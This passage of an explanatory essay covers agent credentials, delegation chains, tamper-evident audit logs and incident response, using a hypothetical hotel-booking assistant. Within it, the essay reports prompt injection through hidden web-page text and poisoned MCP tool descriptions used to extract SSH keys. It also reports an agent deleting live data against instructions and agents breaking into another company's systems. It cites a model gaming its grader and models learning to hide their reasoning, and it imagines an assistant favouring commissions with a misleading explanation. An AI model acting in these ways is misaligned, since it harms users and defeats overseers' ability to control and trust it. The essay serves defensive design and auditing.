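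Short token lifetimes limit that delay. The OpenID Foundation recommends that most agents' tokens expire within minutes, yet its members have seen companies store tokens that last four months. An assistant on a 24-hour errand can hold a five-minute token and renew it for as long as the delegation lasts. Once the user cancels, the next renewal fails, so a stolen copy works for five minutes at most.

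Many agents use only an API key, a fixed string of characters that gives anyone who has it access to a service. NIST's engineers observe that such keys do not prove identity, usually give broad access, and are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. The OpenID Foundation wants companies to stop using them, but it noted in March 2026 that most model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required a key for direct access to their models. A careful deployer therefore has to put a gateway between the agent and the model provider to hold the key, so that the agent never has access to it.

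### What the Model Context Protocol leaves optional

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for AI agents to find and use outside tools and data. It relies on OAuth for permissions, but authorization is optional, so a tool can follow MCP without checking whether the agent has permission to use it. Tools that run on the user's computer normally use whatever credentials they find there. Tools that check permissions over the web are supposed to use OAuth 2.1, a newer version of the standard, but they choose their own scopes (the permissions an agent can be given), and MCP has no common way to express a limit such as "lodging up to $600".

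This may explain why *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) says in one place that MCP requires OAuth 2.1 and in another that MCP recommends it. A contract clause requiring a supplier to support MCP does not require any access control, so the contract has to specify access control separately.

### The hotel booking as a credential

Suppose the user's payment provider issues the hotel assistant a credential for lodging only, at most $600 including tax, valid for 24 hours, with no right to pass it on. The provider approves a payment only if all four conditions hold:

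- the seller is a hotel or other lodging
- amount already spent + new charge ≤ $600
- the present time is before the expiry time
- the agent presenting the credential is the one named in it

| Request | Decision | Was it the right result for the user? |
|---|---|---|
| A $560 room near the meeting | Allow | Yes |
| A $900 room | Refuse | Yes |
| A $300 flight | Refuse | Yes |
| A second room at $300, after one at $560 | Refuse | Yes |
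| A $560 room, 30 hours later | Refuse | Probably, though the user may still need a room |
| A $560 room an hour from the meeting | Allow | No |
| A $590 room that pays the assistant's provider a commission, when a better one costs $520 | Allow | No |

For the second condition, the token must contain a spending limit and the payment provider must keep a running total of what the assistant has spent. Ordinary OAuth scopes are too coarse for this, since they tend to cover whole categories such as reading a calendar. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detailed permissions.

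The time limit also has to allow for delayed charges. Many hotels charge the guest at check-out, perhaps two weeks after the booking, and cannot collect payment if the credential covers only charges made within 24 hours. The scope should give the assistant 24 hours to book a room and let that hotel collect the agreed amount later.

A "no passing on" rule is hard to enforce if the credential is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key, so a copy is useless without the key. This stops another agent from using the token directly, but the assistant could still make a booking because another agent asked it to.

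No spending limit can prevent the errors in the last two rows. The user could add conditions, such as a refundable room within a mile of the meeting, but someone has to be able to check them. A payment provider can see the price and the type of business but probably doesn't know where the meeting is.

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to apply least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs, when nobody can fully predict what it will need. Ibrahim and Li suggest restricting which resources an agent can reach instead of listing every permitted action. For example, an agent might be able to edit proposals but have no access to budgets. This works better for files than for purchases, because restricting resources may not separate two rooms at the same hotel that differ only in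 price and cancellation terms.

Even a rough limit can prevent serious damage. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions a company whose agent deleted live data while trying to fix a problem, despite instructions not to run destructive commands. A credential that did not permit deletion would have prevented this, provided the agent had no other access to the data. NIST's engineers warn that agents may exploit software flaws or find forgotten credentials that give them more power. A deployer who narrows an agent's permissions should also remove any old credentials the agent could find, and can run it in a sandbox, a closed environment that contains only what it needs.

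### When agents delegate to other agents

The hotel assistant might book through a travel company's agent, which then calls a hotel group's agent. The OpenID Foundation warns that the last service in such a chain may receive a request that identifies only "Agent D", not the person who started it or the agents in between.

A subagent must never hold more authority for a task than the agent that called it. Otherwise, an agent could get around its own limits by delegating. Suppose the travel company's agent can spend up to $10,000 on behalf of its business customers, and the assistant asks it for a $900 room. If the hotel checks only the travel agent's permissions, it will accept the booking even if $900 exceeds the assistant's own limit. Security engineers would call the travel agent a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

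The solution is to allow only what both agents are permitted to do:

authority for the task = authority of the caller ∩ authority of the subagent

When limits of $600 and $10,000 both apply, the effective limit is $600. Each further delegation can keep or lower that limit but cannot raise it. Engineers call this attenuation.

Attenuating each credential does not limit the total authority granted. If the assistant gives two subagents a $600 credential each, neither has more authority than the assistant, but together they can spend $1,200. The assistant must either divide the budget between them or count their spending toward the same running total.

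It can also be hard to tell which of two scopes is narrower. "Refundable rooms up to $600" and "any room up to $500" overlap, but neither contains the other. Ibrahim and Li concede that each field needs its own rules for comparing scopes, so a general-purpose identity system cannot make that comparison for hotels, hospitals and software companies alike.

Current standards handle these chains badly because OAuth's designers planned for the simpler case of one application acting for one user. Ibrahim and Li explain that a chain of agents would need several nested tokens. Each token's contents are fixed when it is issued, so they cannot reflect later changes, and an agent may come up with an action that no scope covers. Engineers are developing a specification called Transaction Tokens to carry information about the original permission along the chain and help ensure that authority shrinks on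 the way.

### Two designs for chains of delegation

Ibrahim and Li, who work at a Huawei research centre in Germany, propose keeping a live map of delegations. When an agent asks for access, the system looks for an unbroken chain of delegations back to a person who has access themselves. It also checks that the agent is working in a part of the organisation where the resource belongs. In set notation, those who may open a folder are:

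P ∪ (S ∩ D)

An agent needs to be active in the relevant part of the organisation and connected by a valid chain to someone who already has permission.

In Ibrahim and Li's example, a user named Bob delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent may view an engineering folder because Bob may view it and the agent has a session in the engineering department. When the hour ends, the delegation expires and the agent loses access at the next check. It would also lose access if an administrator ended its session or withdrew Bob's permission to view the folder.

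The design covers six kinds of delegation: complete, limited to certain actions or resources, subject to conditions, limited in time, limited to a number of further delegations, and dependent on approval by several people. The hotel credential combines several of these and allows no further delegation. Complete delegation is equivalent to letting the agent impersonate the user, so it brings back the original problem unless the records still distinguish the agent from the user.

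A company can add this system to its existing permissions without rewriting them. The main weakness is that everyone has to consult a central engine they all trust. That is reasonable inside one company, but a hotel abroad can't normally query the internal records of a guest's employer. Ibrahim and Li measured how much the system slows access checks on large synthetic sets of permissions, but this does not show how well administrators would maintain the map in a real company.

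Ramil and colleagues, at universities in Bangladesh and Australia, assume instead that the parties share no trusted authority. They think a central registrar is a poor fit because agents can be copied and retired within moments across platforms that do not trust each other. In their design, each agent has a decentralized identifier, an address created from a public key. The agent proves that the address is its own by signing with the matching private key.

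Other parties can then give the agent verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that anyone can check. For example, a credential might show that a named person has authorised the agent to spend $600 by tomorrow. A shared registry, usually a blockchain, holds the public keys and a record of revoked credentials.

The ABCD framework has four layers. The algorithmic layer records a fingerprint of the model, the behavioural layer tracks how it performs over time, the cryptographic layer holds the agent's identifier, and the delegation layer ties the agent's actions to a responsible person for a limited period. The first two layers address the gap in SPIFFE and are meant to catch a deployer who builds a good reputation with one model and then secretly replaces it with another.

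It is doubtful that these checks would work well. A fingerprint of a model's files doesn't prove that those files are producing the current answers. Specialised hardware could help, but Ramil and colleagues leave it out so that their design will work widely. The design therefore relies mostly on the behavioural check, which a substitute model might pass by acting normally until a valuable transaction came along. Developers also update their models often, and every legitimate update changes the fingerprint.

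Ibrahim and Li's design is better at withdrawing authority when circumstances change, while Ramil and colleagues' is better at passing proof between parties that don't know each other. The two designs could work together, since Ibrahim and Li allow their engine to take information from decentralized identifiers. For the hotel booking, the central design looks more practical because the user and the hotel already rely on a payment system, which could check the chain for both of them. The decentralized design is more useful where no such intermediary exists.

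### Where official standards stand

A February 2026 NIST paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing standards, including OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and MCP, to agents. It asked, but did not settle, what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should last beyond a single task, and how to connect an agent's actions to a person's authorization. The project would at first cover only agents within organisations and exclude outside agents from untrusted sources, so it would not help a hotel deal with a stranger's assistant.

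The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Two industry coalitions, for example, asked for records that distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did, as Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. Auditors should have as much say as identity engineers in what these records must contain.

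NIST acknowledged in its August post that consumer agents are the harder case. A business has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself, and may not be able to tell that it is an agent. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is working on ways to link agents to their users, but this work is at an early stage. On October 27 NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series intended to set out principles for designing such systems. The demonstration project was still only planned in November.

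The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), on March 20, before NIST had finished collecting comments. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the US government had no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

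In "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services", which Crowell & Moring date to May 1, 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand recommend that organisations grant agents only the permissions their tasks require, start with low-risk work, and require human approval for high-risk actions. They also advise organisations to keep a registry of authorised agents and regularly compare it with the agents actually running. An organisation cannot revoke the permissions of an agent it does not know about, but keeping track of every agent is hard. Crowell & Moring cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that an average Fortune 500 company will have 150,000 agents within two years.

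The agencies also call for "centralized policy decision points for each action", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. This is much closer to Ibrahim and Li's design than to Ramil and colleagues'. It makes sense for the agencies' audience, organisations that control their own networks. The guidance is voluntary, although Crowell & Moring expect it may influence what the US government requires of its suppliers.

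### Privacy and dependence on large providers

A person can compare hotel prices without saying who they are. If websites demanded a credential from every agent, they would learn who was behind each search, and a hotel could raise its price for someone who had to be in town that night. Governments and companies can avoid much of this by requiring credentials only for actions that need authority, such as paying, and not for looking at public prices.

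Even for a payment, the hotel may only need to know that someone has authorised up to $600 and will be responsible if something goes wrong. A verifiable credential can be designed to reveal only those facts. The assistant could also use a different identifier at each hotel, so that hotels could not combine their records to track the user.

Changing an assistant's identifier each time protects its user from tracking, but it also prevents a hotel from recognising the assistant that cancelled five reservations at the last minute. Someone must be able to connect the identifier to a person, and whoever can do so can also track that person. The rules should therefore specify who holds this information and when they may disclose it, for instance only in a dispute or under a court order. Suppliers' advice deserves some caution. Persona (2026), which commented on NIST's plans, sells identity checks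 and would gain from a rule that every agent must be tied to a verified person.

Credentials could also make users dependent on a few large companies. A hotel can easily check that a signature is genuine, but it still has to decide whose signatures to trust. The OpenID Foundation says many companies now maintain lists of trusted issuers by hand. It expects large organisations to set their own policies, and smaller ones and ordinary users to adopt a trust service that someone else runs. A hotel might find it easiest to accept credentials only from three well-known providers, which would shut out an independent assistant however secure it was.

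The foundation's answer is OpenID Federation, a standard that lets a service follow a chain of signed statements from an unfamiliar issuer to an authority it already trusts. This would make small issuers easier to accept, but services could still refuse them. Decentralized identifiers don't solve the problem either. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can create valid ones at almost no cost, so the hotel still has to find out who vouches for the agent. A public register of providers could provide some of that information.

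Another objection is that these measures are too much trouble. In *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, the OpenID Foundation warns that teams will cut corners if security requirements are too burdensome. Its members report that companies give their identity teams days, not months, to connect agents to internal systems. Cutting corners is even easier for consumers, who can give an assistant a password in a few seconds. A limited credential has to be almost as easy to set up, perhaps with a single screen that shows the amount, the purpose and the expiry time. Services can also push people toward limited credentials by blocking agents that log in as their users, though only if they can detect them.

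### How prompt injection misuses valid permissions

Identity checks establish who is making a request and whether they have permission, but prompt injection changes what an authorised agent asks for. For example, a hotel's web page might contain hidden instructions for AI assistants to book its $595 nonrefundable suite. If an assistant obeys, the payment provider has no grounds for refusing, because the user is genuine, the credential names that assistant, and the price is within the limit.

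Least privilege limits the user's loss to $600, rather than everything the card would allow. Ibrahim and Li argue that developers should build such limits into the system because instructions to a model cannot reliably prevent prompt injection once the model has powerful tools. However, limiting each user's loss doesn't limit what an attacker can earn in total. If 10,000 assistants read the page and 2% of them obey, the hotel collects 200 × $595 = $119,000. Each payment looks normal, and only someone who compares many of them, such as the payment provider, is likely to notice the attack.

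Private information is harder to protect than money because it has no equivalent of the $600 limit. To keep the assistant from entering private messages into strangers' web forms, the user could let it read only messages about the trip. A developer could also split the work between two agents. One would read the email and pass only the dates and the city to the other, which would use the web and couldn't leak the messages because it would never see them.

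Tools can also contain malicious instructions. Agents decide how to use an MCP tool partly by reading its description, which the tool's supplier writes. The OpenID Foundation describes demonstrations in which a harmless-looking tool, such as one that provides a random fact of the day, later changed its behaviour to steal data or manipulate other tools. Researchers at Invariant Labs used such attacks to extract SSH keys, which give access to remote computers, from the widely used AI applications Claude Desktop and Cursor.

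A credential is therefore safest where the model cannot read it. A separate gateway can hold the credential and attach it to a request after checking that the action is within scope. The agent can then use the credential but cannot be tricked into revealing it.

The user can still be tricked. MCP has a feature called elicitation, which lets a tool ask the user for more information, such as a preferred room type. NIST's engineers warn that someone could use it to ask for a password, although MCP's rules advise against requesting sensitive information this way. A user who complied would give away full access to the account, even if the assistant's credential had limits. Services can reduce this risk by replacing passwords with keys stored on the user's device, which nobody can type into a form.

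## Keeping records and auditing them

The hotel assistant's credential can't stop a $590 booking that earns the assistant's provider a commission, so someone has to discover the problem afterwards from a record of what the assistant did. A card statement isn't enough, because it shows that the user paid a hotel $590 but not what the user asked for or which other hotels the assistant found.

### What a useful record holds

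A useful log entry holds the instruction, the authority the agent relied on, the options it considered, the action, the result, the model version and any human approval. Here is an invented entry for the hotel booking:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | User, 2 March, 09:02: "Book a hotel for my work trip, $600 at most." |
| Authority relied on | Credential 4471, which the payment provider issued to this assistant for this user. Lodging only, up to $600 including tax, expires 3 March at 09:02, no passing on. |
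| Options considered | Hotel A: $520, refundable, 0.3 miles from the meeting, no commission. Hotel B: $590, nonrefundable, 0.6 miles, 10% commission to the assistant's provider. Hotel C: $640, over the limit. |
| Action | 09:15: paid $590 to Hotel B. |
| Result | Hotel B confirmed the room. $10 of the limit remains. |
| Model version | Model release of 14 February, deployer's instructions revision 31, booking tool version 2.4. |
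| Human approval | 09:14: user approved after four seconds. The screen showed only Hotel B. |

The options show the commission, and the approval field shows why the user did not object. But the entry does not prove that the assistant favoured its provider, because Hotel A may have sold out at 09:10. The log therefore also needs to include failed attempts and attempts that a control blocked. If the payment system refuses a $900 charge, nobody loses money, but the deployer should want to know why the assistant attempted it.

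The entry lists the instructions and the tool as well as the model because a change to any of them can alter what the agent does, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). It should also make it possible to trace the action to a person, so if the assistant books through a travel company's agent, the log needs to include the credential used at each step.

### Making tampering visible

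The agent should not write its own log. The gateway that holds its credential can record each request as it passes through, so the record does not depend on what the agent later reports.

The deployer may also have a reason to alter the log, for instance after a customer complains. Engineers can make alterations visible by giving each entry a fingerprint, a short code that a program computes from the entry's contents and the fingerprint before it:

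fingerprint of entry n = H(contents of entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

H is a hash function, which gives a completely different fingerprint if even one character changes. If someone changes $900 to $590 in entry 40, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. The deployer could recompute them all to hide the change, so an outsider needs a copy of the latest fingerprint. If the deployer sends one to its auditor every hour, it can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without detection.

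This method cannot reveal an action that nobody logged. To find unlogged actions, an auditor has to compare the log with records that the deployer does not control, such as the payment provider's list of charges. Websites could supply more of these records if agents identified themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found only one, ChatGPT Agent, that signed its web requests so that a site could verify where they came from. Six agents presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers.

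### Why an agent's own explanation is weak evidence

Suppose the hotel assistant adds a reason to the log entry: "Hotel B was the best match for location and comfort." The distances in the log contradict the claim about location, and nobody can check the claim about comfort. Even a plausible reason may not be why the assistant chose Hotel B.

Training can make the problem worse. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarizes an argument by Apollo Research in which a developer notices alarming reasoning during training and responds by training the model on nicer-looking examples. After enough rounds, the model may have learned to write acceptable reasons without changing what it does.

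The explanations are still worth keeping, because an incriminating one is much stronger evidence than an innocent one. If the assistant had written that Hotel B pays a commission, an auditor would have good reason to investigate, but its failure to mention the commission does not clear it. Six of the 30 agents in the Index showed users only a summary of their reasoning and left out their actions, which are the more reliable part of the record.

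### Three kinds of audit

An audit can examine a deployed agent's actions, the deployer's procedures, or the developer's models and safeguards. A company that advertises an "audited" assistant could mean any of these.

| What the audit examines | Who does it | Access it needs | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions | The deployer's own auditors for routine checks, and an outside auditor if customers or regulators will rely on the result | The log, the scope of each delegation, and outside records such as card payments | How often the agent broke its rules during a given period |
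| The deployer's procedures | An accounting or security firm | Written rules, permission settings, approval records, staff interviews and trial runs | Whether the controls exist and worked when the auditor tested them |
| The developer's models and safeguards | Specialist AI evaluators, with security experts | Several versions of the model, some without safeguards, plus training records, test results and staff | Whether the developer's safety claims hold, at a stated level of confidence |

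An audit of actions covers only past behaviour. If the hotel assistant broke no rules in March and its deployer changed the model on 1 April, the March result is poor evidence about April. An audit of procedures is better at showing whether the deployer would notice a change for the worse. The auditor might try to charge $601, use a credential that the user has revoked, or find out who reads the alerts. However, a deployer can follow all its procedures and still run a model that favours commissions.

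Accountants already do much of this second kind of work. For example, they conduct SOC 2 examinations, which are standard reviews of how a service company protects its customers' data. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the American accountants' professional body and the AI Underwriting Company now offer these examinations together with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

Deployers and developers often cannot inspect each other's work. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot, whose customers build agents from its templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the customers cannot examine the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a leading model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. That requirement may be too strict for simple questions. For example, a payment record can show whether an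 agent ever spent more than $600, whatever model it used. The requirement is more convincing for questions about how the agent would behave in a situation that has not yet come up.

### How many actions to check

A program can check every entry against some rules, for instance by comparing each charge with the limit in its credential. Other rules need human judgement, such as a rule against opening emails the assistant has no need to read. For these, the auditor usually has to check a sample of entries.

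Suppose that a share p of all actions breach the rules and the auditor checks n actions at random. Each has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, so:

chance of seeing at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have at least a 95% chance of including a breach in the sample, the auditor needs to sample n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) actions, where p is the share of actions that breach the rules. That is 299 actions if the breach rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%, or roughly 3 divided by the breach rate. The size of the log hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

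An auditor who finds no breaches in 299 actions can report with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below about 1%. A log of a million actions could still contain almost 10,000 breaches.

This calculation holds only if the log is complete, the sample is random and the auditor can recognise every breach. If an agent used a forgotten credential that bypassed the gateway, no sample from the log would include what it did. If the deployer chose the 299 entries, the result would mean very little. And if the auditor recognised only half of the breaches, a true rate of 1% would look like 0.5%, and the auditor would need to sample 598 entries.

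Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare disasters. Detecting a one-in-a-million breach with the same confidence would take about three million checks. Examining every action of the most dangerous kinds and sampling the rest works better. In Anthropic's study, 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, a log of 100,000 actions would contain about 800 irreversible ones, few enough for people to read them all.

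Reading entries one by one may not reveal the commission problem either. The auditor has to compare many choices to find it, as in tests of loyalty.

### What developers disclose

Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 facts about each of the 30 agents they studied, as of 31 December 2025, using public information and corrections from developers. Eight of the facts concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and for these they found nothing public for 135 of 240 entries (56%). The missing share was highest for agents that companies use to automate work (66%) and lowest for chat assistants with tools (44%).

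The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety test results, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23 agents. Only four agents had their own safety report, rather than one about the underlying model. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields.

An empty field does not prove that nobody tested the agent, because Staufer and colleagues ran no tests themselves and a company may keep its results private or give them only to large customers. But they gave every developer four weeks to correct the entries, and only four developers made substantive comments. A customer choosing an agent also can't rely on a test whose results are secret. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found much more information about agents' capabilities than about their safety, although it selected agents by different criteria.

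Ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed trace of their actions along with the model's reasoning. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. A buyer who intends to audit an agent should therefore check before signing that it can export a full log.

### Proposals and pilots for auditing developers

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that started in January 2026. He told Fortune (2026) that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts and that "they kind of write their own rules".

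The proposal has four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor does | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests several versions of a system and reads selected documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company hides |
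| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Repeats some of the company's tests, samples its logs and interviews staff | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Monitors the company continuously, with full access to models and decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Uses tamper-evident logs throughout, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

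They recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of leading models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Both levels are better at catching carelessness than at catching lies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if investment began soon.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one system may not hold for the rest. An auditor might approve a well-guarded public chatbot while staff use a version with fewer safeguards and more permissions. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help carry it out as an agent, one harmless-looking step at a time.

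Apollo Research wants auditors to see unfinished models too, since a tendency to deceive could appear during training and be hidden by the end. According to MINT Research, Apollo tested intermediate versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one scenario, a late version did what its grader would reward, against the developer's wishes, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. An auditor who saw only one version would have missed that change. Apollo has an interest in demand for such assessments because it hopes to conduct them itself.

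Access is difficult because a developer does not want to hand over its model, and an evaluator does not want to reveal test questions that the developer could use to train the next one. In August 2026 AVERI and Google tested a solution on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. The model and the questions were encrypted and placed in an enclave, a sealed computing environment that neither side could look into. Both sides first approved the code that would run there, and the hardware produced a signed statement that it was running that code. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Google DeepMind (2026) calls it the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary model of this class.

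The pilot shows that the method can work on a real commercial model, but AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. It could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and verified the statement from the hardware. The model also fitted on a single chip, unlike the largest models. The encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, so most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. The test questions concerned harmful answers, so the pilot did not audit what an agent does with tools.

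In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of the AI agents it uses internally.

Outside audits are about to become more common. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. From 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require developers of leading models with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits every year and publish summaries. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 0.2% of its annual sales. The same audit could ruin a small company that deploys a booking agent, which is a good reason to ask such a company for an audit of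 its logs instead.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

The September accord behind the White House pledges does not specify who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai, who makes this criticism, runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. But the gap is real, because under the accord a developer could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, or agree on an audit scope that leaves out the main risks.

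Financial auditors have struggled for decades to stay independent, since the companies they audit usually pay them. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. A fee that does not depend on the result is not enough to make an auditor independent, because the auditor may still hope to be rehired.

One safeguard in finance is to limit the share of income an auditor may receive from one client, often to 10% or 15%. This limit is hard to apply to auditors of leading AI developers because there are so few developers. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House agreement and earned the same from each would get about 17% of its income from every client. It would need other business, or the limit would have to be higher.

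Changing who pays would address the problem more directly. Brundage has suggested that developers could pay into a common fund, or that they "can pay but not select" their auditors. A public body could assign an auditor to each developer and decide whether to renew the contract. This would remove auditors' incentive to please the developer, though the public body would need enough expertise to choose well. AVERI took no payment for the Gemini pilot and refuses cash from leading AI companies, but it accepts credits to use their models, including Google's.

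Control over an audit's scope can matter as much as the fee. In August 2026, METR published an independent review of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, but the terms agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training. A company may have legitimate secrets to protect, but readers need to know what it kept out of the review. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors widen their inquiry as they learn more, and draw unfavourable conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason.

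Finally, if an auditor cannot publish, only the client learns the findings. AVERI gave Google a confidential report on the Gemini test, and neither released a score. That was reasonable for a trial of the method, but a confidential report would do little to help outsiders decide whether to trust the model. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the board the full report and the public a shorter version. The company could correct factual errors but not change the conclusions. A contract should at least guarantee the auditor's right to publish the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusion and any refusal of access.

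Auditors also need oversight. After Enron's collapse, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. Even with such a board, a clean financial audit does not rule out fraud, though people tend to believe it does. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. This could happen if a developer used a narrow audit to defend itself in court against a claim about something the auditor never examined.

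### Limiting what the log reveals

A complete log of the hotel assistant's work would show where the user is staying, whom they are meeting and which emails the assistant opened. Some of those emails are from people who never agreed to having them read or logged. An employer could use the log to monitor its staff, and a thief who copied it could learn these details without breaking into the mailbox.

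British regulators ask for both auditable records and restraint in the use of personal data, as Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) notes. A deployer can do much to meet both demands by recording less. The log needs to show that the assistant opened a particular email at 09:04, but it can hold a reference to the email instead of a copy. If an auditor has to read the email, the user or a court can allow access.

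Retention limits reduce the risk further, and different details can have different limits. In the hotel case, the deployer might keep the full entry for six months, long enough for the user to dispute the charge. It could then delete the name, instruction and travel dates, and keep the price, commission and alternatives for three years so that an auditor could look for bias. Audits have to fit this schedule, because an auditor who comes once a year cannot sample full entries that the deployer has already deleted.

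If a tamper-evident log chains entries together using the details themselves, deleting a detail changes the entry's fingerprint and breaks the chain. The usual solution is to build the chain from fingerprints of the details instead. The deployer can then delete a name without breaking the chain. Short details need extra protection, because someone could compute the fingerprint of every possible travel date and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to each detail before computing its fingerprint prevents this, as long as the deployer deletes the number along with the detail.

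The remaining protection is to restrict who can read the log. Users should be able to see their own entries. An auditor checking 299 actions needs the entries for those actions and enough context to judge them, but not the whole database. An auditor looking for bias needs prices and commissions but not names. The deployer should record every time someone reads the log, and the auditor should check these access records too.

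## Responding to incidents and reporting them

An audit next month can't help a user who is about to lose money this week. Suppose the deployer put the $600 limit only in the hotel assistant's instructions, and the assistant pays $900 for a room. The user can get the money back only if someone notices before free cancellation ends.

### Control incidents and near-misses

The most detailed US guidance on such events is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST published in October 2026 with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the term US federal documents now use for AI. The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that breach their operator's stated or implied limits. A control incident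 can happen during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The $900 booking could be a control incident if the assistant mistook a nightly rate for the full price, since the agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example. The same booking would not count if a prompt injection on a hotel's website caused it, because the agencies treat an attacker's text as an instruction. The user loses the same amount either way, and the deployer may not know the cause for days, so the deployer should respond to both the same way and classify the incident later.

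If the payment provider refuses the $900 charge, the deployer has a near-miss to investigate. The $590 booking that earns a commission is probably neither an incident nor a near-miss, because the definition depends on the limits the operator sets, and an operator that profits from commissions is unlikely to have banned them.

### The order of work

The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, though it says they may also apply to deployers. A deployer can follow these steps in order, though some will overlap: notice the problem, stop the agent, keep the evidence, tell those affected, tell the authorities, restart only after checks, and publish what happened.

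Third parties may notice an incident first, so the agencies recommend giving them a channel to report it. For example, a hotel that receives 40 strange reservations in an hour needs a way to reach someone at the deployer who can act.

That person also needs the authority to stop the agent while the facts are unclear. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a rule the company adopted after its agents broke into another company's systems. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Stopping the hotel assistant means revoking its credential and halting any subagents. A needless pause might delay the user by an hour, which is much less harmful than a series of wrong bookings.

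The agencies put collecting evidence before shutting the agent down in their list, because a shutdown can destroy records. If the agent is still spending money, the deployer should suspend it first, without deleting it. In early July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt a damaged internal service, which erased messages that its agents had left there for one another. The people in charge did not yet understand what the messages meant. The hotel assistant's deployer should save the log, the model version, the instructions and a copy of the hotel's page, which may change by the next day. It should also pause the routine deletion of log entries.

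The user then needs to know the price, the cancellation deadline and what the deployer is doing about it. If the cause was a faulty update, other users may have the same problem and need a warning too. This first message doesn't have to explain the cause.

Restarting an agent is risky because the people who want it back may be the ones judging whether it is safe. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the federal guidance calls for senior executives to be more personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. For a booking assistant, a sensible process is to repeat the task that went wrong in a test environment, try a few forbidden purchases, and have someone outside the product team approve the restart.

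### The breach of Hugging Face

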